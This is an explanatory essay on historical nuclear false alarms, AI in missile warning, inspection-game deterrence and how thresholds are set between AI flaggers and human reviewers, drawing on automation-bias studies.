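The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, reports in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) that satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile from Russia and the northern radars about 15. Waiting for the radars to confirm a satellite warning uses up roughly half the time available. There may be no time to wait if the missile comes from a submarine. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call about it at four in the morning and wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

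In 1980 most missile warning data went first to NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's backup. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so the other three could check what NORAD sent them.

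When data were ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels, each involving more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater published the number of calls held at each level.

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
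| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Sources disagree about whether a fifth threat assessment conference took place on 6 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists one, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the alarm did not reach that level.

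The first level needs a very low threshold so that it misses nothing, and the later levels keep most of the resulting false alarms away from the president. The low threshold also meant that duty officers held about seven display conferences a day, none of which concerned a real attack. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

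Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects: the rocket body of October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that the range of possible paths for one missile in the March launch included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers.

### November 1979: test data on a live screen

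On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the test data had somehow reached the live display. The computers automatically passed the warning on to other command centres.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, which accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft were taking off or about to, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

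Other accounts are less reassuring. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the first warning that an "attack was underway". Either Brown's figure of six minutes is too low, or NORAD and the Pentagon disagreed for a while.

The test data simulated a real attack, so NORAD staff could not immediately tell from the screen that the attack was false. The direct sensor feeds revealed the mistake because the test data had not passed through them.

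The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the false alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion because the data came from software that was being tested. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

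NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get one for lack of funds. GAO reports that NORAD built a separate test site for $16 million after the alarm. Keeping test data off the live computers is a sound remedy even if nobody knows exactly how the data got through.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's screens showed nothing. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

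The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's reports to the other posts. To check the lines, NORAD continuously sent a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. Officers had the last two clues only because the fault was random. If the chip had sent the same plausible figure everywhere, the screens would have matched, but they would still have been only one piece of evidence because they all got the figure from NORAD.

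The Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, the start of the conference led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. When a procedure treats another post's alarm as new evidence, one fault can cause a series of responses.

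NORAD installed software to catch the error and then ran the computers in the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the fault recurred, the software failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

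The eventual changes addressed the shared route. NORAD stopped using the format of attack warnings to test its lines, added a screen showing what it was sending, and had software compare outgoing messages with the original data. The command posts also opened a permanent voice line.

The Strategic Air Command raised its own threshold too. In June, Brown (1980) had argued in *False Missile Alerts* that bombers had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely, because they had little time to escape. By July, according to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, the command would wait until either NORAD had medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. A very low threshold had made sense for starting engines, a minor step that crews could reverse. But checking a direct feed takes seconds, so the new rule avoided many false alarms with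 little delay, provided that the direct feeds worked.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and even the date is uncertain. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the calls better, and 2,200 looks like one of the numbers the chip produced.

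### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles rather than five. He also distrusted the new satellites. The ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. RFE/RL reports that investigators traced the alarm to a satellite that had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

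Petrov's first reason was a good one. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, a report of five reduced the odds of an attack by a factor of up to 100. But he was assuming that the United States would begin with a large attack, which would have been wrong if it had planned a small first strike against Soviet leaders. The radars provided independent evidence, but only after he had made his decision. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, later judged the whole system capable of detecting a massive attack but unreliable for smaller ones, which is another reason to doubt a report of five missiles.

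Much of this story rests on interviews that Petrov gave years later. Physics Today calls Soviet retaliation against a real attack almost certain, and RFE/RL goes further, writing that his superiors would have approved a counterstrike if he had passed on the warning. Nobody can know that, because his superiors could also have waited for the radars. Soviet engineers later had the system cross-check its reports with a satellite in a different orbit, which would see the same clouds from another angle.

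Podvig (2025) names this alarm and one in January 1995 as the two most prominent early-warning events. In the later case, the radar correctly detected a large research rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway on 25 January to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

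A second sensor would not have prevented this false alarm, because a satellite could have confirmed that there was a rocket but not that it carried scientific instruments. The missing notice could have settled the question at once. Governments later revised their procedures for announcing launches, and in 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened. It is still uncertain how close Russia came to a mistaken response, because much of the story depends on Yeltsin's statement and press reports.

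### The Hawaii alert of 2018

The Hawaii alert shows that people, like computers, can fail to give independent confirmation. On 13 January 2018 the state's emergency agency warned people in Hawaii by mobile phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications.

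A supervisor started an unannounced drill during a change of shift by playing a recorded message to three officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill". At 8:07 a.m. one officer sent the live alert. That officer later stated in writing that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The others in the room understood that it was an exercise. Investigators could not interview the officer, so they did not judge whether the statement was credible.

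The only check was a prompt asking whether the officer was sure. The prompt used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and the officer answering it already believed in the missile. The agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. A second officer would probably have stopped this alert, but a recording without the word "exercise" could have misled both officers. A call to the US Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile, would have been a stronger check because its information came from a separate source.

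Correcting the alert was also slow. The agency took 13 minutes to post on social media that there was no threat, and the governor took longer because he didn't know his Twitter password. Sending a correction through the system that had carried the alert took 38 minutes, because nobody had prepared one. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes those minutes as a time of "confusion, fear and uncertainty". The agency has since written a correction template. A quick correction reduces the harm of a false alarm, so an agency that can send one can issue warnings when a threat is less probable.

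### Working checks or good luck?

Officials usually present the American alarms as evidence that the checks work. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980 because trained people had evaluated the data correctly. A commentary in Warrior Maven also calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and notes that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

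Critics think this confuses a good result with a safe system. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He thinks officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

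Good outcomes alone cannot settle the argument, because even if each of five serious false alarms had carried a 45% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 5% chance that all five ended harmlessly. How people rejected each alarm is more useful evidence. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared NORAD's reports with direct sensor data and saw that the two disagreed, which is how a check should work. Hart and Goldwater's confidence about those alarms is therefore largely justified.

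Their conclusion does not extend to worse conditions. Soviet test launches were common, and one during the June fault could have given officers a real missile track alongside the false numbers. In a crisis, officers would also have had good reason to consider an attack more likely before seeing any warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed false data, because they found an "air of confusion" even after officers knew the data were false. In Petrov's case, the outcome depended more on one person's judgement, and in the Norwegian case, the safeguard meant to prevent the alarm had failed.

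In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive, Odom argued against launching land-based missiles quickly on an electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough". A country that can retaliate after an attack loses less by waiting, so submarines at sea can reduce the danger from false alarms even if sensors do not improve.

### Where AI is entering missile warning

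*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways the United States could use AI as it modernises its nuclear command and warning systems. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the military, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of past launches, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

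Software that better distinguishes missiles from false alarms could make warnings much more reliable. If it cut a sensor's false reports from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without missing any missiles, one report would raise the probability of an attack from one in a million to 1% instead of 0.1%. Two independent reports would raise it to 99% instead of 50%. Developers can measure the reduction in false reports, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to check for misses. They have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations, and an enemy's first strike might look different.

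Fault detection would help only if it covered the whole system. The sensors were working in both November 1979 and June 1980, so a program that monitored only their readings would have detected no fault. In June 1980 the fault was between NORAD's computers and the other command posts.

Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. The Norwegian rocket posed this problem. Developers could give the software information about current tensions, but officials would then need to know they had done so to avoid counting the tensions twice.

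The most serious new danger may come from using one model to interpret every sensor. Suppose the improved software reads both the satellite and the radar, and 10% of each sensor's remaining false reports come from a flaw in the model that affects both at once. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real is only 9%, compared with 50% for the two older, independent sensors. Each sensor would give fewer false reports than before, but the two would falsely agree about ten times as often. An official who still treated agreement as independent confirmation would be far too confident that the attack was real.

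A model that interprets both satellite and radar data could make them appear to agree when they don't. If it has learned that satellite alarms usually precede radar tracks, it could classify faint radar noise as a missile because the satellite has reported one. It could also dismiss two true signals as sensor faults. The official would see one confident assessment, as the commanders did with the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship.

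Combining the data may still help officers understand an attack quickly, so the remedy is to keep a separate way to check the result. Each sensor could have its own model, with different training data where possible, and the command posts could keep receiving readings that have not passed through the combined model. Engineers could also test the software by adding a false launch to the satellite data while leaving the radar data unchanged. If the software's reading of the radar changes, its satellite and radar reports are not independent.

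## Opponents who adapt to the threshold

Smugglers, fraudsters and rival states may adapt when officials change a threshold, unlike a river, which does not flood more often because a town has become slower to evacuate. If customs officers start searching lorries only on very strong evidence, smuggling becomes safer and more people will try it, so the base rate of smuggling depends partly on the threshold. If an official uses the base rate measured under one threshold to calculate a new one, the base rate may change soon after the new threshold takes effect.

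According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), the political scientist George Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. People commit it when they treat an opponent as part of nature, for example by estimating how probable a violation is without considering how the violator will react to that estimate.

### The inspection game

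Game theorists study the problem with a simple model called the inspection game. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and a potential violator decides whether to break a rule, without either knowing the other's choice. An inspection costs c and always catches a violation in time to prevent any loss. An undetected violation costs the inspector L. A violator gains g if there is no inspection and loses f if there is one.

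Suppose it costs £200 to search a lorry, and a smuggled load that gets through does £10,000 of harm. The smuggler makes £3,000 from a successful trip and loses £12,000 if officers search the lorry. If officers searched every lorry, nobody would smuggle and the searches would waste money, but if they never searched, everyone would smuggle and searching would be worth the cost. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, officers search some of the time and smugglers smuggle some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

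Let p be the probability of an inspection and q the probability of a violation. The violator has nothing to gain by changing when the expected gain from a violation equals the expected loss, and the inspector has nothing to gain when an inspection costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent:

- violator: (1 − p) × g = p × f, so **p = g / (g + f)**
- inspector: c = q × L, so **q = c / L**

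At the port, officers search 20% of lorries, and 2% of lorries carry smuggled goods. The smuggling rate has settled at the officers' cost-loss ratio. If more lorries carried smuggled goods, officers would gain by searching more, which would deter smugglers. If fewer did, officers would search less and smuggling would rise again.

Harsher penalties therefore reduce searches but not smuggling. If a smuggler stood to lose £27,000 instead of £12,000, officers would search only 10% of lorries, but 2% of all lorries would still carry smuggled goods. A scanner that halved the cost of a search would reduce the smuggling rate to 1%.

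### When penalties do matter

This result holds only if the penalty makes no difference to the inspector. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a €3 fare, a €60 fine and checks that cost €1.50 each, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers would travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine would halve both shares.

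The Munich model also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random, and that some habitual fare-dodgers could tell when one was coming.

The basic game also assumes that violators care only about their expected gain, that both sides know each other's costs, and that the inspector is free to inspect more or less often. Many people would never smuggle, however unlikely they were to be caught. If fewer than 2% of drivers would smuggle even with no searches, the port has no reason to search anyone. And if the law fixes the number of searches, officers can't cut back when penalties rise, so harsher penalties do deter smuggling.

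People also don't adjust instantly. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy peers who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fall in cycles around the equilibrium rates. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminated either crime or honesty, and high penalties made crime more likely to be the one eliminated. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while moderate ones did worst. But the simulated citizens can only copy each other, so crime cannot return once the last criminal is gone. The results give good reason to doubt that penalties never reduce crime, but they are a poor guide to how large penalties should be.

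### Committing in advance

The inspector does much better by committing to an inspection rate before the violator decides. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. Suppose the port announces that it will search a random 21% of lorries. A smuggler would then lose £150 per trip on average, so anyone who weighs the odds will stop. The searches cost the port £42 per lorry. Officers searched almost as often in the original game, but searches and undetected loads together cost the port £200 per lorry. Harsher penalties also become useful. If smugglers stood to lose £27,000, searching 11% of lorries would be enough to deter them.

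Such a commitment is hard to keep because once smuggling stops, the searches find nothing and each one looks like a waste of £200. A port that judges its officers by their seizures will soon cut back, and smuggling will return. One remedy is to schedule inspections using a random device that outsiders can check. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calls this device a "roulette wheel" and credits the idea of leadership to a 1966 analysis by Michael Maschler. In the paper's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period. The violator obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them at every opportunity afterwards, so an agency that uses up its inspections early loses the benefit of its commitment.

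Avenhaus extends the idea to tests that produce false alarms, such as checks on whether a state is obeying an arms control treaty. A false alarm harms a state that has done nothing wrong, which weakens its reason to comply. The state will comply only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it loses from false alarms. The inspector therefore does best to announce the lowest false alarm rate that still makes compliance worthwhile, which means using the strictest threshold that still deters cheating. That threshold depends on what the state stands to gain and lose.

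### Detection as deterrence

Like an inspector's assistant, software that looks for intruders on a computer network tells staff which sessions to investigate. In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) found that when hackers adapt to such software, its value to a firm comes from deterring them, and that a badly set threshold can leave the firm worse off than having no detector.

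An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Investigating a session costs the firm 1 unit and, if the session is an attack, prevents a loss of 50, so C/L is 2%. Every attack also does 10 units of harm that investigating cannot undo. A hacker gains 3 if the firm doesn't investigate and loses 2 if it does, so attacking stops being worthwhile once the firm investigates 60% of attacks. The detector has a d′ of 2, and the firm can choose a lenient threshold or a strict one. The table gives the equilibrium for each, per 1,000 sessions.

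| | No detector | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | – | 84% | 50% |
| **False alarm rate** | – | 16% | 2% |
| **Attacks** | 20 | 4 | 38 |
| **Investigations** | 600 | 115 | 233 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | – | 2% | 47% |
| **Total cost in units** | 1,200 | 230 | 1,384 |

With the lenient threshold, the firm can investigate 60% of attacks by looking into about 71% of its alarms. It has reason to keep investigating until the chance that an alarm is real falls to 2%. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about five, so attacks have to become very rare before the chance falls that low.

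With the strict threshold, the firm would investigate only half of attacks even if it looked into every alarm, so hacking would still be worthwhile. To deter hackers, the firm must also investigate some sessions that set off no alarm, which makes sense only if such a session has at least a 2% chance of being an attack. Because sessions without an alarm are less likely to be attacks, the firm will investigate them only if attacks become more common than they were without the detector.

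The false alarm ratio is badly misleading here. The lenient threshold costs the firm only a sixth as much as the strict one, even though 98% of its alarms are false and nearly half of the alarms at the strict threshold are real. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, described a similar effect in arms control. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted to monitor Soviet compliance in ways that would leave little doubt. O'Neill replied that a better system can leave more doubt about a suspicious finding, because a state that knows how good the system is will rarely dare to cheat. He blamed "myopic thinking", which ignores the other side's reaction.

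Deterrence works only if hackers know roughly how likely the firm is to catch them and have something to lose. If nobody can punish a hacker in another country, f is zero and g/(g + f) is 100%, so the hacker would be deterred only if detection were certain. The detector is then useful only for stopping attacks, and the firm can calculate its threshold much as it would for a storm.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

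A lower threshold discourages attacks in the network example, but between two armed states it can provoke one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

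Schelling (1980) turned this into a model of surprise attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and suffering one is worth −h. If both attack at once, each gets zero. A side therefore loses 1 − h by attacking a peaceful opponent, and loses h by failing to attack an opponent who is attacking. Putting these losses into the formula gives p\* = 1 − h, so if h is 0.5, a side should attack when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50%.

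He found that fear does not necessarily create more fear. Suppose both sides know the chance that each will attack without good reason. If that chance is below p\* for both sides, neither chooses to attack, so neither has any added reason to fear the other. If it is above p\* for either side, both attack.

Imperfect warning systems do allow fear to build gradually. If a state thinks an attack has become more likely, a weaker warning is enough to reach its p\*. The state is then more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

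The table shows the course of a crisis between two rivals, again with invented figures. Both have warning systems with a d′ of 2, and both attack when they get a warning. If their weapons are very vulnerable, failing to strike an attacker might be four times as bad as attacking by mistake, so p\* would be 20%. If their weapons could survive an attack, attacking by mistake might be nine times as bad as failing to strike an attacker, so p\* would be 90%.

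| | Vulnerable weapons (p\* = 20%) | Survivable weapons (p\* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate attack | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate at the best threshold | 8% | 0.07% |
| Chance of any attack, including one set off by a false alarm | 17% | 10.1% |
| The same chance after both sides adjust again | 22% | 10.1% |

When weapons are vulnerable, two rounds of adjustment raise the chance of an attack above 20%, and each side then has a reason to attack even if it has received no warning. Fear of an attack hardly grows if the weapons can survive one.

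This is why Schelling welcomed missile submarines on both sides, and even hoped navies would never learn to find them. He thought a rich country might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Larger arsenals could be safer than small ones for the same reason. If each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying an enemy missile on the ground, an attacker needs just over 200 to reduce a force of 200 below 100, but more than 2,400 to reduce a force of 800 below 100. He admitted this calculation was too simple to justify an arms race.

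A promise to wait for stronger evidence could also break the loop, and both sides would be better off if both kept it. But neither side can check how long the other's officers would wait in an emergency, and neither could collect compensation for a broken promise after a nuclear war. The promise is most believable from a country whose weapons would survive an attack, because it could wait and still retaliate.

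The main objection to a high threshold is that an enemy who knows about it may be tempted to attack. If a successful surprise attack were worth 1.5 to the enemy and peace were worth 1, the enemy would gain by attacking if the warning system had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the attack in time. Schelling accepted that a country in this position may have to live with some risk of false alarms. The objection is much weaker when a country can retaliate no matter how late it decides, because the enemy then gains little from the country's caution.

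### Whether to publish a threshold

An agency that warns of storms has no reason to hide its threshold, because storms cannot react to it. When the threat is a human opponent, there are good arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. An announcement can deter only people who hear it and believe it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the other side its procedures, and conclude that under reasonable conditions the other side will then comply. Openness can also reassure a rival. Schelling quotes General Leslie Groves as saying that the Soviet Union would be much less likely to attack if it knew that the United States would not attack first.

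Violators who know the exact cut-off can try to stay just below it. The agency would then see fewer warnings and might wrongly conclude that violations had become rare.

An agency can announce how often it inspects, what the penalties are, how many errors of each kind it makes and how it weighs them, while keeping confidential the exact cut-off score and the signs that raise a case's score. Smugglers learn from the port's announcement that officers will search 21% of lorries, but not which ones. Random checks on cases below the cut-off also make the cut-off less useful to know. To deter violations on their own, random checks would have to catch a share g/(g + f) of them, which may cost too much, but even a few checks reduce the expected gain from staying just below the cut-off.

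Deliberate vagueness is a poor substitute for random checks. Schelling argued that keeping an enemy guessing works only if the outcome is partly out of one's control. If a government merely says that it may respond, and the enemy can see that it would rather not, the threat looks like a bluff. Random checks avoid this problem because nobody decides at the last moment whether to carry them out.

Secrecy also harms the public, because people who are wrongly flagged can't challenge a rule they have never seen, and voters can't judge whether an agency weighs misses against false alarms reasonably. OpenAI's referrals to the police illustrate what could be published and what could stay secret. Publishing detailed criteria might help someone who is planning violence avoid a referral, but publishing figures for needless referrals and missed attacks would not. An independent inspector could see the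 exact threshold and report whether it was defensible.

An agency may not be able to keep its threshold secret for long. An organised group that encounters a system many times can get a fair idea of how strict it is, while an innocent person flagged once learns almost nothing. The agency should therefore prefer a threshold that would still work tolerably well if its opponents knew it.

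## Dividing the decision between the AI and the official

An AI system usually flags a case, and a person decides whether the flag justifies a response, such as ordering an evacuation or sending out the police. Together they form a single detector with two thresholds: the score at which the AI flags a case and the strength of evidence the person needs before acting. An agency that sets one threshold without considering the other can do worse than if it had used the AI alone.

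### Two thresholds in sequence

Suppose the river town asks a hydrologist to review every storm the AI flags, and evacuates only if the hydrologist agrees. A review costs £10,000, a hundredth of the cost of a needless evacuation. The hydrologist uses evidence the AI lacks. She confirms 95% of real floods and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless storms.

Let r be the share of real events that the reviewer confirms, w the share of non-events that the reviewer wrongly confirms, and k the cost of a review. Flagging a real flood costs k and prevents a loss of M with probability r. Flagging a harmless storm costs k and causes a needless evacuation, costing F, with probability w. The AI should therefore flag a storm when the odds of a flood exceed

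**(w × F + k) / (r × M − k)**

For the town, this is (0.1 + 0.01) / (47.5 − 0.01), a probability of about 0.23%. Without a reviewer, the threshold was just under 2%. The table gives the results per 1,000 storms.

| AI threshold | Reviewer | Storms flagged | Misses | Needless evacuations | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 96 | 2.6 | 89 | 216.5 |
| 2% | Careful | 96 | 2.9 | 9 | 156 |
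| **0.23%** | **Careful** | **402** | **0.9** | **39** | **88** |
| 0.23% | Approves everything | 402 | 0.4 | 392 | 417 |

Adding a careful reviewer while keeping the AI's old threshold prevents most of the needless evacuations but slightly increases the number of missed floods, because the reviewer can only dismiss flags. Lowering the AI's threshold sends more of the floods to the reviewer, and the extra false flags do little harm because most lead only to a £10,000 review.

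If the reviewer approves everything, the low threshold costs the town almost twice as much as having no reviewer. The formula accounts for this: when r and w are both 1, it gives a threshold of about 2% again. Few reviewers are that careless, but if the hydrologist approves more than about a quarter of flags without really looking, the town would still do better to keep the AI's threshold at 2%.

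The lower threshold also makes the reviewer's job harder, because only 2.4% of flagged storms now cause floods, down from 7.7%. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. An agency that lowers its AI's threshold should therefore not assume that its reviewers will stay as accurate.

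The AI's flagging threshold should also be higher when reviews are expensive. With this hydrologist, it should be above 2% if a review costs more than about 83% of what a needless evacuation costs.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In many jobs the person also sees some evidence directly, as a control-room operator does. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement using signal detection theory and showed that the alarm setting that works best for the machine alone is not generally best for the machine and operator together.

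The official should also use a different threshold depending on whether the alarm has sounded. Suppose the town's AI is set at 2% and the official has a separate report from a farmer upstream. To justify evacuation, the AI's output and the report must still have a combined likelihood ratio of at least about 2. An alarm is about eight times as likely before a flood as when no flood is coming, so after one, the official should evacuate unless the farmer's report is fairly reassuring, with a likelihood ratio below 0.24. If the AI is silent, the report needs a likelihood ratio above 7. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, cites experiments in which people adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough.

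Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, calls acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and relaxing when it is silent "reliance". False alarms damage compliance because they lower the chance that an alarm is real, while misses damage reliance because they raise the chance of a real event when no alarm sounds. Lowering the town's threshold from 2% to 0.23% makes each alarm less convincing but cuts the chance of a flood after no alarm from 0.28% to 0.07%. The town gains from that reduction only if staff then spend less time watching the storms the AI has not flagged.

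Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that frequent false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, so the two are not completely separate. People who have stopped believing a system's alarms may reasonably doubt its silence too.

### Too much trust and too little

Several experiments suggest that professionals are poor at catching an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

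Training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who got unaltered advice scored 85% on average, and those who got deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. Both experiments show that a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how many AI errors the reviewer will catch. They do not show that AI advice is harmful overall, because the researchers chose how often it was wrong.

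Professionals can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the predictions of a system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist would often be better than asking the radiologist to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment.

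A manager therefore learns very little from how often staff agree with the AI. An agreement rate of 90% could mean that staff approve almost everything or that the AI is usually right. To find out which, the agency can have staff record their own view before they see the AI's, then compare both views with the outcome.

The evidence about public officials is more limited but somewhat more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran survey experiments in the Netherlands, one with more than a thousand civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the experiments did not show whether participants judged either kind of advice well.

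An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined real decisions by call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and the study later recalculated what they should have been. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. Reviewers who have their own evidence are much better placed to catch an error than those who see only the AI's output.

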